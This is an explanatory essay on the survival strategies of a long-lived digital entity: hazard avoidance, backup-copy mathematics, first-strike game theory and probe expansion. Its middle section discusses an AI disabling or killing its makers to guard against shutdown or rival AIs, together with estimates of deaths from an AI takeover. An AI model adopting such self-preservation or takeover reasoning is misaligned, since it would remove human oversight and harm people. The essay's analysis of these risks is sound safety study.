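Hardened chips are another option. Sinclair and Dyer put them about ten years behind the best commercial technology, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for commercial AI satellites because they are slow and expensive. A billion-year-old entity could presumably tolerate that lag. It could also keep replacing ordinary chips, provided the factory making them was well shielded.

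Moving away is practical because the stars that cause core-collapse supernovae are easy to spot. They are hot and extremely bright, and live for only about 3 to 40 million years. At 10 kilometres a second, an entity would travel about 10 parsecs in a million years. Voyager 1 is going faster than that, so an entity with a million years' notice could get that far away with very modest engines.

Other explosions give less warning. A white dwarf about to become a type Ia supernova can be faint. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) puts the danger distance for a biosphere at about 100 parsecs for type Ia supernovae and 14 parsecs for core-collapse supernovae. It uses 1,000 parsecs for gamma-ray bursts, which concentrate their energy into narrow beams. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* gives the threshold for serious ozone loss from a burst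 as 100 kilojoules per square metre. That much energy would deliver a dose of about 280 gray to unshielded silicon, enough to make most commercial parts fail. But many bursts last only seconds, so a planet or moon would protect everything on its far side.

An entity might instead prevent the explosion by removing gas from the star. A star of ten solar masses would have to lose about three to fall safely below the threshold for core collapse. Such a star shines roughly 5,000 times as brightly as the Sun. If the entity could use all of that power to lift the gas, the work would take something like 100,000 years, and the star would otherwise live for more than 20 million. The star therefore supplies enough energy, and the gas would be useful as fuel. But nobody knows how to build the equipment, and moving 20 parsecs away looks much easier.

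### How many copies are enough

All of these precautions leave some risk. If a machine has a constant chance μ of destruction in each period, its chance of lasting n periods is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. Copies around other stars could restore it after a loss. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, showed that adding one copy a year gives a real chance of surviving for ever, if the copies fail independently and the survivors replace every loss. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing each year, the chance that the machine survives for ever is about 29%.

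Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found that the number of copies can grow much more slowly. With N(t) copies in period t, the chance of losing them all is μ^N(t), so the chance of surviving for ever is the product over all periods

P = ∏ (1 − μ^N(t))

No fixed number of copies is enough for the entity to survive indefinitely. If it keeps three copies and each has a 1% chance of being lost in a given period (μ = 0.01), the chance of losing all three in that period is one in a million. The entity has a 37% chance of lasting a million periods, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million.

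Sandberg and Armstrong's result is that N(t) = logₐ(t) suffices for any a between 1 and 1/μ. The proof takes three steps:

1. μ^logₐ(t) is the same as t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) / ln a.
2. If a is less than 1/μ, then b is greater than 1, and the sum of t^(−b) over all t is finite.
3. If the risks have a finite sum and each is less than 1, the product P is greater than zero.

With μ at 0.01 and a at 10, b is 2, so the risk in period t is 1/t². The entity starts at t = 10 with one copy. Each factor can be written as

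1 − 1/t² = (t − 1)(t + 1) / t²

and when the factors are multiplied together almost everything cancels, leaving P = 9/10. A 90% chance of surviving for ever therefore takes six copies at t = 1,000,000 and nine at t = 1,000,000,000.

This treats N as a continuous number. Rounding up to whole copies raises the chance to about 98%, while rounding down lowers it to about 37%, because the entity then spends 90 periods with a single copy. If a were 100, the schedule would give three copies at t = 1,000,000 instead of six, the risks would be 1/t, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

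The number of new copies needed in each period follows from the losses. On average (1 − μ)N(t) copies survive, so the survivors have to make

N(t + 1) − (1 − μ)N(t)

The copying rate equals μN(t) for replacements plus a small amount for growth. At t = 1,000,000 it is about 0.06, or one new copy every 17 periods. Sandberg and Armstrong give a rate that approaches 1/μ, which would be 100 here. They appear to have used μ, the share of copies lost, where they needed 1 − μ, the share that survives. The mistake doesn't affect their proof, and correcting it shows that survival requires much less copying than their formula suggests.

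The farther apart the copies are, the longer it takes to replace a lost one. A single ordinary supernova would not destroy two copies 100 parsecs apart, but a message between them would take 326 years, and a probe would take far longer. A period in the model may therefore have to last thousands of years, and μ has to cover everything that could go wrong in that time.

Copies that are close together provide less protection. Sandberg and Armstrong show that if a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate, the entity needs about (N − 1)/(1 − r) copies to be as safe as it would be with N independent ones. If half of its copies were around one star, it would need ten copies to be as safe as with six independent ones.

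### Being many or being smart

Eubanks contrasts this strategy with that of a single intelligent system, which can't copy itself and has to predict every danger. In theory, it could have the same 90% chance of survival if its risk in period t were 1/t², which falls from 1% in period 10 to 0.01% in period 100. But it would have to keep getting better at avoiding danger forever.

He illustrates the difference with a game. In each turn the environment is safe, deadly or neutral, and a player chooses whether to take part before finding out which. Taking part in a safe turn extends the player's life. Suppose every odd turn so far has been safe, but turn 999 will be deadly. A single player that has learned to take part in every odd turn dies at turn 999. In a large population whose members follow different rules, some happen to skip that turn, and their descendants carry on.

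A digital entity can make many smart copies of itself, but exact copies wouldn't protect it in this example because they would all have learned the same rule and would all take part in turn 999. For protection, it needs copies that reason differently, which makes it harder to keep their goals the same.

Eubanks also thinks a single intelligent system could be a danger to itself. It has to modify itself to deal with new conditions, so it might one day delete what he calls Rule Zero, the rule against destroying itself. To be sure it never will, it would have to predict the effects of every future modification, including those made by its modified versions. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Eubanks concludes from this that no general method can determine whether self-modifying robots will destroy themselves.

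That is true of programs in general, but an entity only needs an answer for its own. It can restrict itself to designs it can check, such as one that keeps Rule Zero in a part no modification can reach. Eubanks concedes that tools can check particular programs, but he still multiplies the entity's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the probability that a randomly chosen program will halt. This seems wrong, because nobody would choose the entity's program at random. His argument is a good reason for caution about self-modification, but it doesn't show that a careful machine would probably destroy itself.

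### Dangers that reach every copy

Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks, which destroy every copy at once, to matter more in practice than the chance of losing all copies separately. If such a risk has a constant probability ε per period, the chance of surviving n periods can't exceed (1 − ε)ⁿ, however many copies there are. Suppose ε is one in a billion and each copy's separate chance of being destroyed in a period, μ, is 0.01. With five copies, the chance of losing all of them separately in a period is one in 10 billion. Adding more copies would then reduce the total risk by less than a tenth, so the entity should work on reducing ε instead.

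Shared software is one source of ε. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main and backup navigation computers ran the same program and failed within a tenth of a second of each other, because both had to process a number too large for it. Copies of a digital entity would likewise fail together if a particular date or a rare observation triggered a flaw they all shared. An upgrade sent to every copy could also introduce a new shared flaw.

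*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends replication or diversity for critical computations on satellites, but only diversity helps here. An entity could use different program designs, as it would for checking its memory, and test each upgrade on one copy for a few thousand years before sending it to the rest. The system that replaces lost copies also needs backups. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several such systems, plus another to replace any that fail, but admit that flaws in the whole arrangement would eventually limit how much this helps.

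Copies can also be a danger to each other. Eubanks points out that self-replicating probes might evolve and come back to compete with the system that built them. More copies then mean more possible attackers. If each has a one in 10 million chance per period of turning on the rest and destroying them all, and μ is 0.01, the total risk is about

μᴺ + N / 10,000,000

The risk is lowest with four copies. An entity could keep more than four by storing most of them as inactive records, since a copy that isn't running can't attack anyone. It would still need something trustworthy to guard the records and decide when to start them.

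No arrangement of copies helps if matter decays. Some theories predict that protons eventually break down. Experiments have not detected this, and they put the average proton lifetime above about 10³⁴ years for the most closely searched-for type of decay. An entity could move its memory to fresh material, but that material would be decaying at the same rate. If the lifetime were 10³⁵ years, even a store of 10⁸⁰ protons, roughly the number in the observable universe, would be gone after about 2 × 10³⁷ years. Sandberg and Armstrong's schedule, with one-year periods, would require only 37 copies by then.

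## Whether it would have reason to harm biological life

Most writers who worry about machine intelligence expect it to harm living things while getting or guarding something else it wants, rather than out of hatred. How likely this is depends mostly on the entity's final goal and on how much stronger it is than the living things it might harm.

### When harm would pay

Suppose a digital entity can put a number on everything it cares about. Destroying a biosphere would then serve its goals if

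R + T > V + I + C

where

- R is the value of the resources it would gain;
- T is the value of removing whatever threat the living things pose;
- V is the value its final goal places on their survival;
- I is the value of the information that would disappear with them;
- C is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation.

An entity that wants to survey stars, for example, might measure the value of everything in stars surveyed. Dismantling an inhabited planet would give it enough material to survey two more stars. It would also remove a one in 1,000 chance of losing 500 surveys, which is worth half a star, so the total gain would be 2.5 stars. The entity would lose the chance to study the planet, worth one star, and use up a fifth of a star's worth of resources in the attack, for a total loss of 1.2 stars. The planet is therefore safe only if the entity values the life on it, apart from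 the value of studying it, at more than 1.3 stars.

All five quantities are the entity's own estimates, and V can be negative. If the harm is a side effect, the entity doesn't have to attack, so C is zero and R is the effort it would take to avoid the harm. If the entity could remove nearly all of a threat by keeping watch, T should count only the small remainder that killing would remove.

### The makers and life it meets later

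A digital entity's makers are probably the most dangerous living things it will ever meet. They live near it when it has few copies, they know its design, and they may be able to switch it off. They can also build another one, which Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives as a separate reason for a machine to kill its makers. People might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but the next one they built could be a serious rival, and he thinks taking people apart would be easier than reliably stopping them from building it.

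Biological life poses a much smaller threat to an entity once it has spread to many stars. If an entity has a single copy and its makers have a 1% chance of destroying it, its expected loss is 1% of everything it could ever achieve. If it has copies around 1,000 stars and meets a biosphere with a 1% chance of destroying one of them, its expected loss is about a 100,000th of what it has, and it can rebuild the lost copy from the others.

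Unlike strangers, the makers shaped the entity's goals. Even if they failed to make it care about them as they intended, it may still care about them somewhat. Life around another star had no influence on those goals, so V for that life will be zero unless the goals happen to cover living things in general.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

The Earth intercepts very little of the Sun's light. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share is

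πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible conclude that a superintelligent machine would leave us alone, because the Solar System is so large that it wouldn't need anything of ours. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that the businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, and the same share of it is $77. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily afford to, but he would have to want to. In the same way, an entity that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have slightly less energy for everything else if it left a hole for the Earth.

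Soares makes a similar point about the biosphere as fuel, arguing that an indifferent machine would burn it whenever doing so released more energy than it used. Living matter on Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²² joules of chemical energy, which the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. He considers this the wrong comparison because the machine can take energy from both.

The Nautilus article on wars with aliens points out that the asteroid belt and the giant planets have huge amounts of material, so coming here for the Earth's would make little sense. An entity that started on Earth wouldn't have to make the journey, but even Venus has enough mass for nearly six of the 300 K shells described earlier, at a kilogram per square metre. The Earth would be worth dismantling only to an entity that wanted much more than one shell. Because the Earth has about half the mass of the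 four rocky planets, such an entity would give up far more than a two-billionth of its resources by sparing it.

The sunlight figure is also a minimum, because a swarm gives off heat. A shell at 300 K has a radius of 1.7 AU, so the Earth would be inside it. Every square metre of the Earth's surface would receive about 460 watts of infrared from the shell, on top of the roughly 240 watts it absorbs from the Sun on average. That would raise the Earth's radiating temperature from 255 K to about 333 K. Very little life would survive, even if the oceans did not boil.

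A smaller swarm inside the Earth's orbit would instead block the sunlight. The Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared, which plants can't use. If the entity then opened a hole to let sunlight through, the Earth would receive both sunlight and infrared and overheat again. The smaller swarm would also have to run at 400 K or more, so it would erase at least a quarter fewer bits per joule than at 300 K. An entity could get around these problems, for example with mirrors that kept the heat off the Earth or with computers that radiated only outwards. But sparing the Earth would still take some planning and upkeep, which an indifferent entity wouldn't bother with.

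Keeping people alive without the Earth would take much less energy. As Yudkowsky notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving machines the goals their makers intend), replied to Soares in a comment on his post. He thinks an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He estimates that killing everyone would give a machine only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, he argues, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on wildlife, on gods they don't believe in and on treating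 fictional characters well.

Christiano considers the climate a more plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. If a machine economy on the Earth's surface started at the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that human industry uses now and doubled its power every year, its waste heat would warm the planet by about 25 degrees in less than 12 years. The machines could avoid this by moving their industry into space. The main drawback would be delay, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow them down by something like a month.

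A month's delay costs very little if the entity wants as much of the universe as it can get. The expansion of the universe limits its reach to roughly 16 billion light-years. If it starts a year late, the radius it can reach shrinks by about one light-year, and the volume shrinks by

3 / (16 billion) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

A month's delay therefore loses less than a 50-billionth of the total.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources, and that preserving people only as uploads (minds copied into computers) might take a trillionth. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Overall, he guesses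 that about half of the people alive would die and that the chance of extinction is around 25%. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and nobody can check the percentages. One reader who accepted his reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%.

Greenblatt and Yudkowsky essentially agree on the arithmetic. If V and I are exactly zero and nobody else has a say, any gain, whether a millionth or a trillionth, is enough reason to take the sunlight. Once V is above zero, the size of the gain matters a great deal. The two camps disagree about how likely a machine is to end up with a V of zero. Soares thinks that making a machine care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. Christiano expects preferences to form messily, and can't think of a plausible kind of mind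 that would reliably not care at all.

Whether the entity would spare the Earth also depends on how it values additional resources. Suppose it places a fixed value on the Earth's survival. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the Earth's sunlight is worth the same to it whether it owns one star or 100 billion, so owning more stars would not make it more likely to spare us. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it as the last, its loss from giving up a small share is roughly proportional to that share, which shrinks as its resources grow. The Earth's sunlight would be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources if it owned only the Sun, but 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ if it owned 100 billion similar stars, and almost any concern for the Earth would outweigh so small a loss.

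*I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a comment in the debate over Greenblatt's notes, objects that people often set aside a share of their wealth for a cause, but a machine might care in absolute amounts instead. This is a good objection. The argument from tiny shares works for a machine that divides its budget among several aims, as people do, but a machine that adds up everything it values would spare the Earth only if it valued the Earth more than whatever it could make from the Earth's sunlight.

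Greenblatt lists other ways a slight motive could fail. An impatient machine might treat a month's delay as a serious loss. A machine might also never get round to such a small priority, just as human organisations rarely get round to theirs. Machines racing each other might be unable to risk the delay, because a few days' lead could decide who gets most of the resources. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Racing is the most worrying of these possibilities, because it could kill the machines' makers even if every competitor preferred them alive.

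A machine might also care slightly about the wrong thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling humans. It might then replace us with an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt for a different reason. He thinks people would fight back if industrial growth were killing them, unless the machines had disempowered them almost at once. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the makers' fate depends more on T than on R, and even less on the size of the Solar System.

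### Trade, and other powerful entities

The makers might hope to trade for their sunlight. In economics, the law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia would have to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

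The law of comparative advantage doesn't help people much here, because it assumes that both sides go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of feeding. A digital entity would gain from trading with people if they were there anyway, but it might gain more by taking their sunlight and building something more productive with it.

Greenblatt suggests that the entity could meet aliens who cared about species like ours and would reward it for keeping such species alive. Soares accepts this as possible, though he compares the likely result to a zoo. The aliens would have to care about humans in particular, or at least about living civilisations, and not just about happy beings they could make themselves.

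Christiano also mentions the possibility that an advanced civilisation could run simulations of machines that wrongly believe they have just defeated their makers, and reward those that behave kindly. A real entity that knew of this practice couldn't rule out being in a test. If it would lose everything by failing, it should spare the Earth's sunlight whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the argument works only if tests that reward kindness are more common than tests that reward something else, and if the entity takes such reasoning seriously. Soares says that a related argument, in which agents cooperate with distant strangers who reason as they do, has always looked like mumbo-jumbo to him.

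### Striking first

Fear could lead to an attack even if neither side wanted anything from the other. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) start from the view that words get their meaning from how people use them. Someone can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers, but an exchange of radio signals doesn't provide enough shared context. Two civilisations that had found each other would therefore have no way to offer reassurance, and might fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks because it fears that the other will.

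The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the trap works. Each figure is the value of the result to the civilisation making the choice:

| | The other waits | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 10 | 0 |
| It attacks | 8 | 3 |

Both sides do best if both wait. But if p is the chance that the other attacks, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) and attacking is worth 8 − 5p, so attacking is better when p is above 40%. A civilisation with no information might put p at 50%, and would then attack. Game theorists call attacking the risk-dominant choice, because it does better against an opponent who is equally likely to do either. If each side realises that the other is reasoning in the same way, p rises further.

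The payoffs are different when a widely copied entity meets a young civilisation. If the entity has copies around 1,000 stars and the civilisation could destroy at most one, the payoff for waiting and being attacked rises from 0 to about 9.99. Waiting is then better than attacking, which is worth 8, even if the entity is certain that the civilisation will attack. The trap requires that each side can destroy the other, so it fits two digital entities, or an entity and its makers in the early years, much better than it fits an old entity and a planet like ours.

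Distance makes a first strike harder to plan. An entity 100 light-years away sees Earth as it was a century ago. If it launches a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, the weapon will arrive 1,100 years after the events that prompted the attack. By then, humans may have settled other planets or built digital entities of their own. A weapon at 99% of the speed of light would take 101 years, and people on Earth could see the launch at most about a year before impact.

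*Colder Wars* argues that mutual deterrence wouldn't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. The short warning time and the small amount of energy required both count in favour of this view. A 1,000-tonne projectile at 99% of the speed of light carries about 5 × 10²³ joules, comparable to the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than two thousandths of a second. For an entity with a Dyson swarm, C would consist almost entirely of what might happen after the strike.

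Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* considers what might happen after an attack. It draws on the history of nuclear deterrence and concludes that at least some fears of an alien attack are exaggerated. According to Nautilus, Korhonen argued that attackers could never be sure of final victory unless they were completely certain of destroying us. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each settlement has a 99% chance of wiping out a civilisation with one settlement, 90% with ten and only 37% with 100. It also has to find them all. Any survivors would know that they had an enemy, and might know where it was.

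This should deter attacks on a civilisation that has spread out, and perhaps attacks on a planet that might have powerful allies. It gives much less protection to a civilisation that plainly has only one planet and no interstellar weapons. An attacker could still worry that the planet was bait, put there to expose hostile civilisations, but it would lose nothing by waiting.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) offers another way out of the trap. If we found one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more that we hadn't found. If it was 100 light-years away and that spacing was typical, the Galaxy's disc, which is about 50,000 light-years in radius, could contain about 250,000 civilisations. Jebari and Asker reason that something may be preventing so many neighbours from attacking each other. If we and the civilisation we found both believed this, neither would need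 to strike first. This gives some hope but no guarantee, since nobody has said exactly what would prevent the attacks.

An old entity's strongest reason to attack a young civilisation is that, within a few centuries of inventing radio, the civilisation might build a digital entity that could copy itself and compete for stars. The older entity could destroy the civilisation, but it could also leave a copy in the same planetary system to watch for rivals and stop them. If it already has copies around thousands of stars, one more would take only a small share of its resources. Soares's argument that killing is easier than watching is more convincing for a new entity, which might have no resources to spare for guards.

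### Machines that kill by design or by fault

An entity could also destroy life because it was programmed to. Dick mentions the Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction, nearly sentient machines with a standing order to find and destroy life. He says machines could get such purposes from their makers or through their own evolution. He also cites David Brin's 1983 discussion of deadly probes as an explanation for why we haven't heard from anyone, and notes that the probes wouldn't have to be intelligent.

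For such a machine V is negative, so most of the other terms hardly matter. It would attack even a planet that had nothing it could use and posed no threat. Its makers need not have been as hostile. They might have built it as a weapon against one enemy and died out before they could recall it. If its program identified the enemy by radio signals, it could go on attacking every new radio source for a very long time.

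Copying would make a weapon like this far more dangerous, but its copies might also lose its purpose. Hunting takes time and material that a probe could use to build more probes, so probes that skipped it could gradually take over, like the copies that surveyed fewer stars. But selection might favour hunting if the destroyed civilisations would otherwise have competed with the probes for material.

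A few such machines could matter more than many peaceful ones. Susan Schneider warns in her Nautilus essay that one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic, so she considers it reckless to send powerful signals to other stars. If each of a million civilisations has a one in a million chance of producing deadly probes, there is a 63% chance at least one will. But the peaceful majority might be able to stop it, and would have good reason to try.

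A machine could do similar damage without any hostile instruction. De Visscher imagines a species that sends out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and make them suitable for settlers, so that the species has the best chance of survival. He expects such a machine to see any unrelated biological intelligence as neither a threat nor a resource, and to ignore or study it.

That seems too reassuring for the machine he describes. Its job is to change planets for settlers, and a planet suitable for settlers is likely to have life already. If the makers needed a different atmosphere, the machine could kill everything on the surface just by following their instructions. Most digital entities would have no use for air and oceans, but one that served biological makers would look for planets that had them, so serving them could make it more dangerous to other life.

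### Reasons to leave life alone

Dick expects machines to take an interest in living cultures. He infers from his Intelligence Principle that machine civilisations would constantly try to learn about younger ones, much as anthropologists study human origins. Each culture might have developed science, technology and mathematics in its own way. He therefore expects I to be large in the condition for harm.

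Much of that information would fit in an archive, however. If the Earth has ten million species, each with a genome of a billion letters at two bits per letter, their genomes total 2 × 10¹⁶ bits, or 2.5 petabytes. An advanced entity could store that many times over. Once it had copied the genomes, the libraries and as much else as it wanted, the only thing left to learn would be what life did next. The entity would then have a reason to preserve a biosphere if it expected life's future to be surprising and couldn't predict it with fewer resources by running a simulation. An entity that preserved life out of curiosity might still run harmful experiments on it.

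De Visscher gives a more specific reason to wait. A machine intelligence that arose independently might contain algorithms that an older one had never thought of, so the older one might leave a biological species undisturbed until the species had built an AI worth studying. He thinks the two machines would then merge. The main reason for leaving the species alone would then be gone, and it isn't clear what would happen to it.

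In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose the survival of information as a goal that all life, including digital life, could share. They admit they can't prove that life has this goal, and adopt it partly because a shared goal would prevent conflict. By their standard, life on Earth succeeds if the information about it reaches the future. A frozen archive might satisfy that, so an entity with this goal would have reason to preserve a record of us, but not necessarily to keep us alive.

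*Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) bases its case for coexistence on how a digital society reproduces. Living things multiply exponentially and each looks after its own interests, so they end up fighting over resources. A digital society could start up different kinds of individuals when it needed them, leave them dormant otherwise, and divide resources according to goals that all its members shared. Yamakawa concludes that such a society, if properly designed, could be peaceful, use resources sparingly, and support human society for a long time.

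Thrift would help, because an entity that needs less has less to gain from a biosphere. But the argument depends mostly on the machines being "properly designed", and Yamakawa himself expects machines with goals that benefit humanity to become more concerned with their own survival over time. A society without internal conflict could also be very efficient at taking over a planet, and peace among its members wouldn't by itself give them a reason to value biological life.

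*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that powerful agents with conflicting goals often avoid catastrophe by benefiting, avoiding, or ignoring each other. This claim assumes that every agent involved is powerful, so it suggests that two digital entities might avoid catastrophe. A biosphere would be weaker than a digital entity and would have to rely on the entity's indifference, which would keep it safe only while the entity wasn't using the same sunlight.

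Other powerful entities could change that. Bostrom argued in 2024 that advanced civilisations may have norms of their own, and that a newcomer would have prudential as well as moral reasons to respect them. An entity that expected others to punish the destruction of a biosphere would have to add the punishment to C. If it stood to lose everything it had, even a one in a million chance of punishment would outweigh the gain from one planet's sunlight. A very old entity could not easily rule out the existence of an older, stronger one. But we don't know whether any such norms exist, or whether they would protect young biospheres, since they might only settle boundaries between powerful entities.

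Schneider suggests that whether the entity would harm us could depend largely on whether it is conscious. A conscious machine might use its own experience to recognise experience in us, and value us for it. She worries that very capable machines might not be conscious, since people do familiar tasks with little conscious attention and a superintelligence might find everything familiar. But consciousness is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. People know that pigs have experiences and eat them anyway, while a machine that felt nothing could still have a program that gave high priority to the survival of living things.

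### How the final goal affects its conduct

The table shows what the entity would most likely do under several final goals, assuming it is much stronger than the life it meets and nobody else intervenes.

| Final goal | Towards its makers | Towards life it meets later |
|---|---|---|
| Make 32 paperclips and use few resources | Leaves them alone unless they interfere | Probably never meets any |
| Keep its makers safe | Protects them, if it understands "safe" as they do | May take habitable planets for them |
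| Last as long as possible | May disable them while it has few copies | Keeps watch, and attacks only a likely rival |
| Learn as much as possible | Records and studies them, perhaps harmfully | Does the same |
| Calculate as many digits of pi as possible | Takes their sunlight | Takes their sunlight when it arrives |
| Prevent suffering | May alter or end lives that contain suffering | May do the same |
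| Destroy life | Attacks them unless its program exempts them | Searches for it and attacks |

An entity could care about living things and still interfere with them. Soares remarks that people who set out to preserve nature might make deep changes to it, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. An entity that wanted to prevent suffering could do the same to us and consider it kind.

A real entity might also have a mixture of goals. If it mainly wanted digits of pi but gave a billionth of its resources to living things, it would take the stars and most of the planets. That share would be more than enough to keep every human alive in a habitat, but the entity might not think preserving the original Earth was worth the extra trouble.

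## How fast copies would spread and what the silence shows

A digital entity that could build physical copies of itself could reach every star in the Galaxy in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age, even with slow ships. If such entities were common, some should have arrived here long ago. Nobody has found any, but the searches so far would have missed most of the traces they might leave.

### How probes would fill the Galaxy

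A von Neumann probe would fly to a nearby star, mine the asteroids and moons there, build a factory, and launch several copies towards stars that no probe had reached. Each copy would then do the same. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, proposes that the makers send the first probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars. The probe at each of those stars would launch another 1,000 to 10,000, enough in total to reach every star within 100 light-years.

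The number of copies is not what limits the speed. If every probe made one copy per 1,000 years, there would be more than 100 billion probes after 37,000 years, about one for each star. But most of those stars would still be tens of thousands of light-years away. The time to fill the Galaxy depends on how fast the edge of the expansion moves. If each hop covers a distance h at speed v, and a probe spends B years building before its copies leave, the edge moves at

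h / (B + h/v)

Barlow assumes that ships travel 100 light-years per hop at 1% of the speed of light, then spend 1,000 years building before the next hop. Each cycle takes 11,000 years, 10,000 of them in flight, so the edge of the expansion moves at ten elevenths of the ships' speed and crosses the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years, drawn from papers by Hart, Tipler and Eric Jones. The upper figure is Tipler's. Gizmodo reports that Hart also worked out a time of 650,000 years for ships that travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and never stopped to build, or 2 million years with short stops. Apart from Barlow's row, the assumptions in this table are only examples, but they cover the published range:

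| Ship speed | Length of hop (light-years) | Building time (years) | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 10 | 0 | 1 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 10 | 300 | 4 million years |
| 1% of light speed (Barlow) | 100 | 1,000 | 11 million years |
| 1% of light speed | 5 | 500 | 20 million years |
| 10% of light speed | 5 | 10,000 | 200 million years |
| 100 km a second | 5 | 500 | 310 million years |

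Building time matters most when the ships are fast and the hops are short. It hardly matters for slow ships, which spend nearly all their time in flight. Even the slowest expansion in the table takes only 7% of the Earth's age. The edge of the expansion would have to average less than 7 kilometres a second, under half the speed of Voyager 1, to take as long as the Earth has existed. Reliability is the harder requirement for a slow ship, because at 100 kilometres a second its machinery would still have to work after 15,000 years in space.

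### Tipler's inference

Tipler's argument for expecting probes here depends on their low cost to their makers. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams (2026), he writes that a civilisation need only build enough probes to ensure that one copies itself in another system. Probes then reach the rest of the Galaxy "with no further expense to the original species". A single civilisation that did this at any time in the last few billion years would have been enough, even if it wasn't rich or later died out.

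Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects to the idea that the probes are still on their way, because it would require civilisations all over the Galaxy to have started at nearly the same time. An outburst from the black hole at the Galaxy's centre might force life to start over across roughly 10,000 light-years, but the Galaxy is far larger than that, and the explanation would fail if a few civilisations arose outside the affected region.

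Wiley tried to calculate how many probes should be in the Solar System. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies separately, by the share that launch probes, the number of missions each one launches, and the share of the Galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest values were 100,000 societies, 10%, one mission and 1%, which gave 100 probes. His highest gave 100 billion. The result is absurd, as he intended, but it assumes that at least 100,000 societies have existed. It also doesn't subtract probes that wear out or move on.

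Barlow does allow for an end to the expansion. Suppose that civilisations arise once every T years on average, that each one's probes stay active for L years, and that the edge of each expansion moves at speed v (measured in light-years per year) through a disc of radius R. The average number of civilisations with active probes at any one star is then about

L³v² / (3R²T)

If v is 0.01, R is 50,000 light-years and T is a million years, the average is 0.013 when probes stay active for a million years. It reaches 1 when they last a little over 4 million years. The Galaxy could therefore produce thousands of expanding civilisations, and contain plenty of ruins, but still have no working probes around most stars.

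In Barlow's plan, the nearest colonies ask Earth once a century whether to continue, and stop the expansion if they hear nothing for 1,000 years. Makers who died out after 100,000 years would have explored only about 900 light-years. Tipler's inference therefore works best for machines that carry on without their makers, as a digital entity could.

If the argument works, it may apply beyond our Galaxy. Universe Today describes a model by the astronomer David Kipping in which probes spread between galaxies like an infection, while the expansion of the universe pulls the galaxies apart. He argues that probes able to cross the Milky Way quickly could also reach other galaxies.

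### Whether anyone would dare to build them

Tipler's argument drew many replies. Science Frontiers summarised an early one in 1982 under the headline *Don't build von neumann machines*. Carl Sagan and William Newman made that case at length in 1983. According to Wiley, they argued that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutated probe might destroy its makers' planet or turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself.

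Wiley answers that engineers could make a faulty copy unable to start, a safeguard Tipler had already suggested. He also compares copying probes to cell division. Visiting every star takes about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a cancerous probe in the whole Galaxy should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, even without careful engineering.

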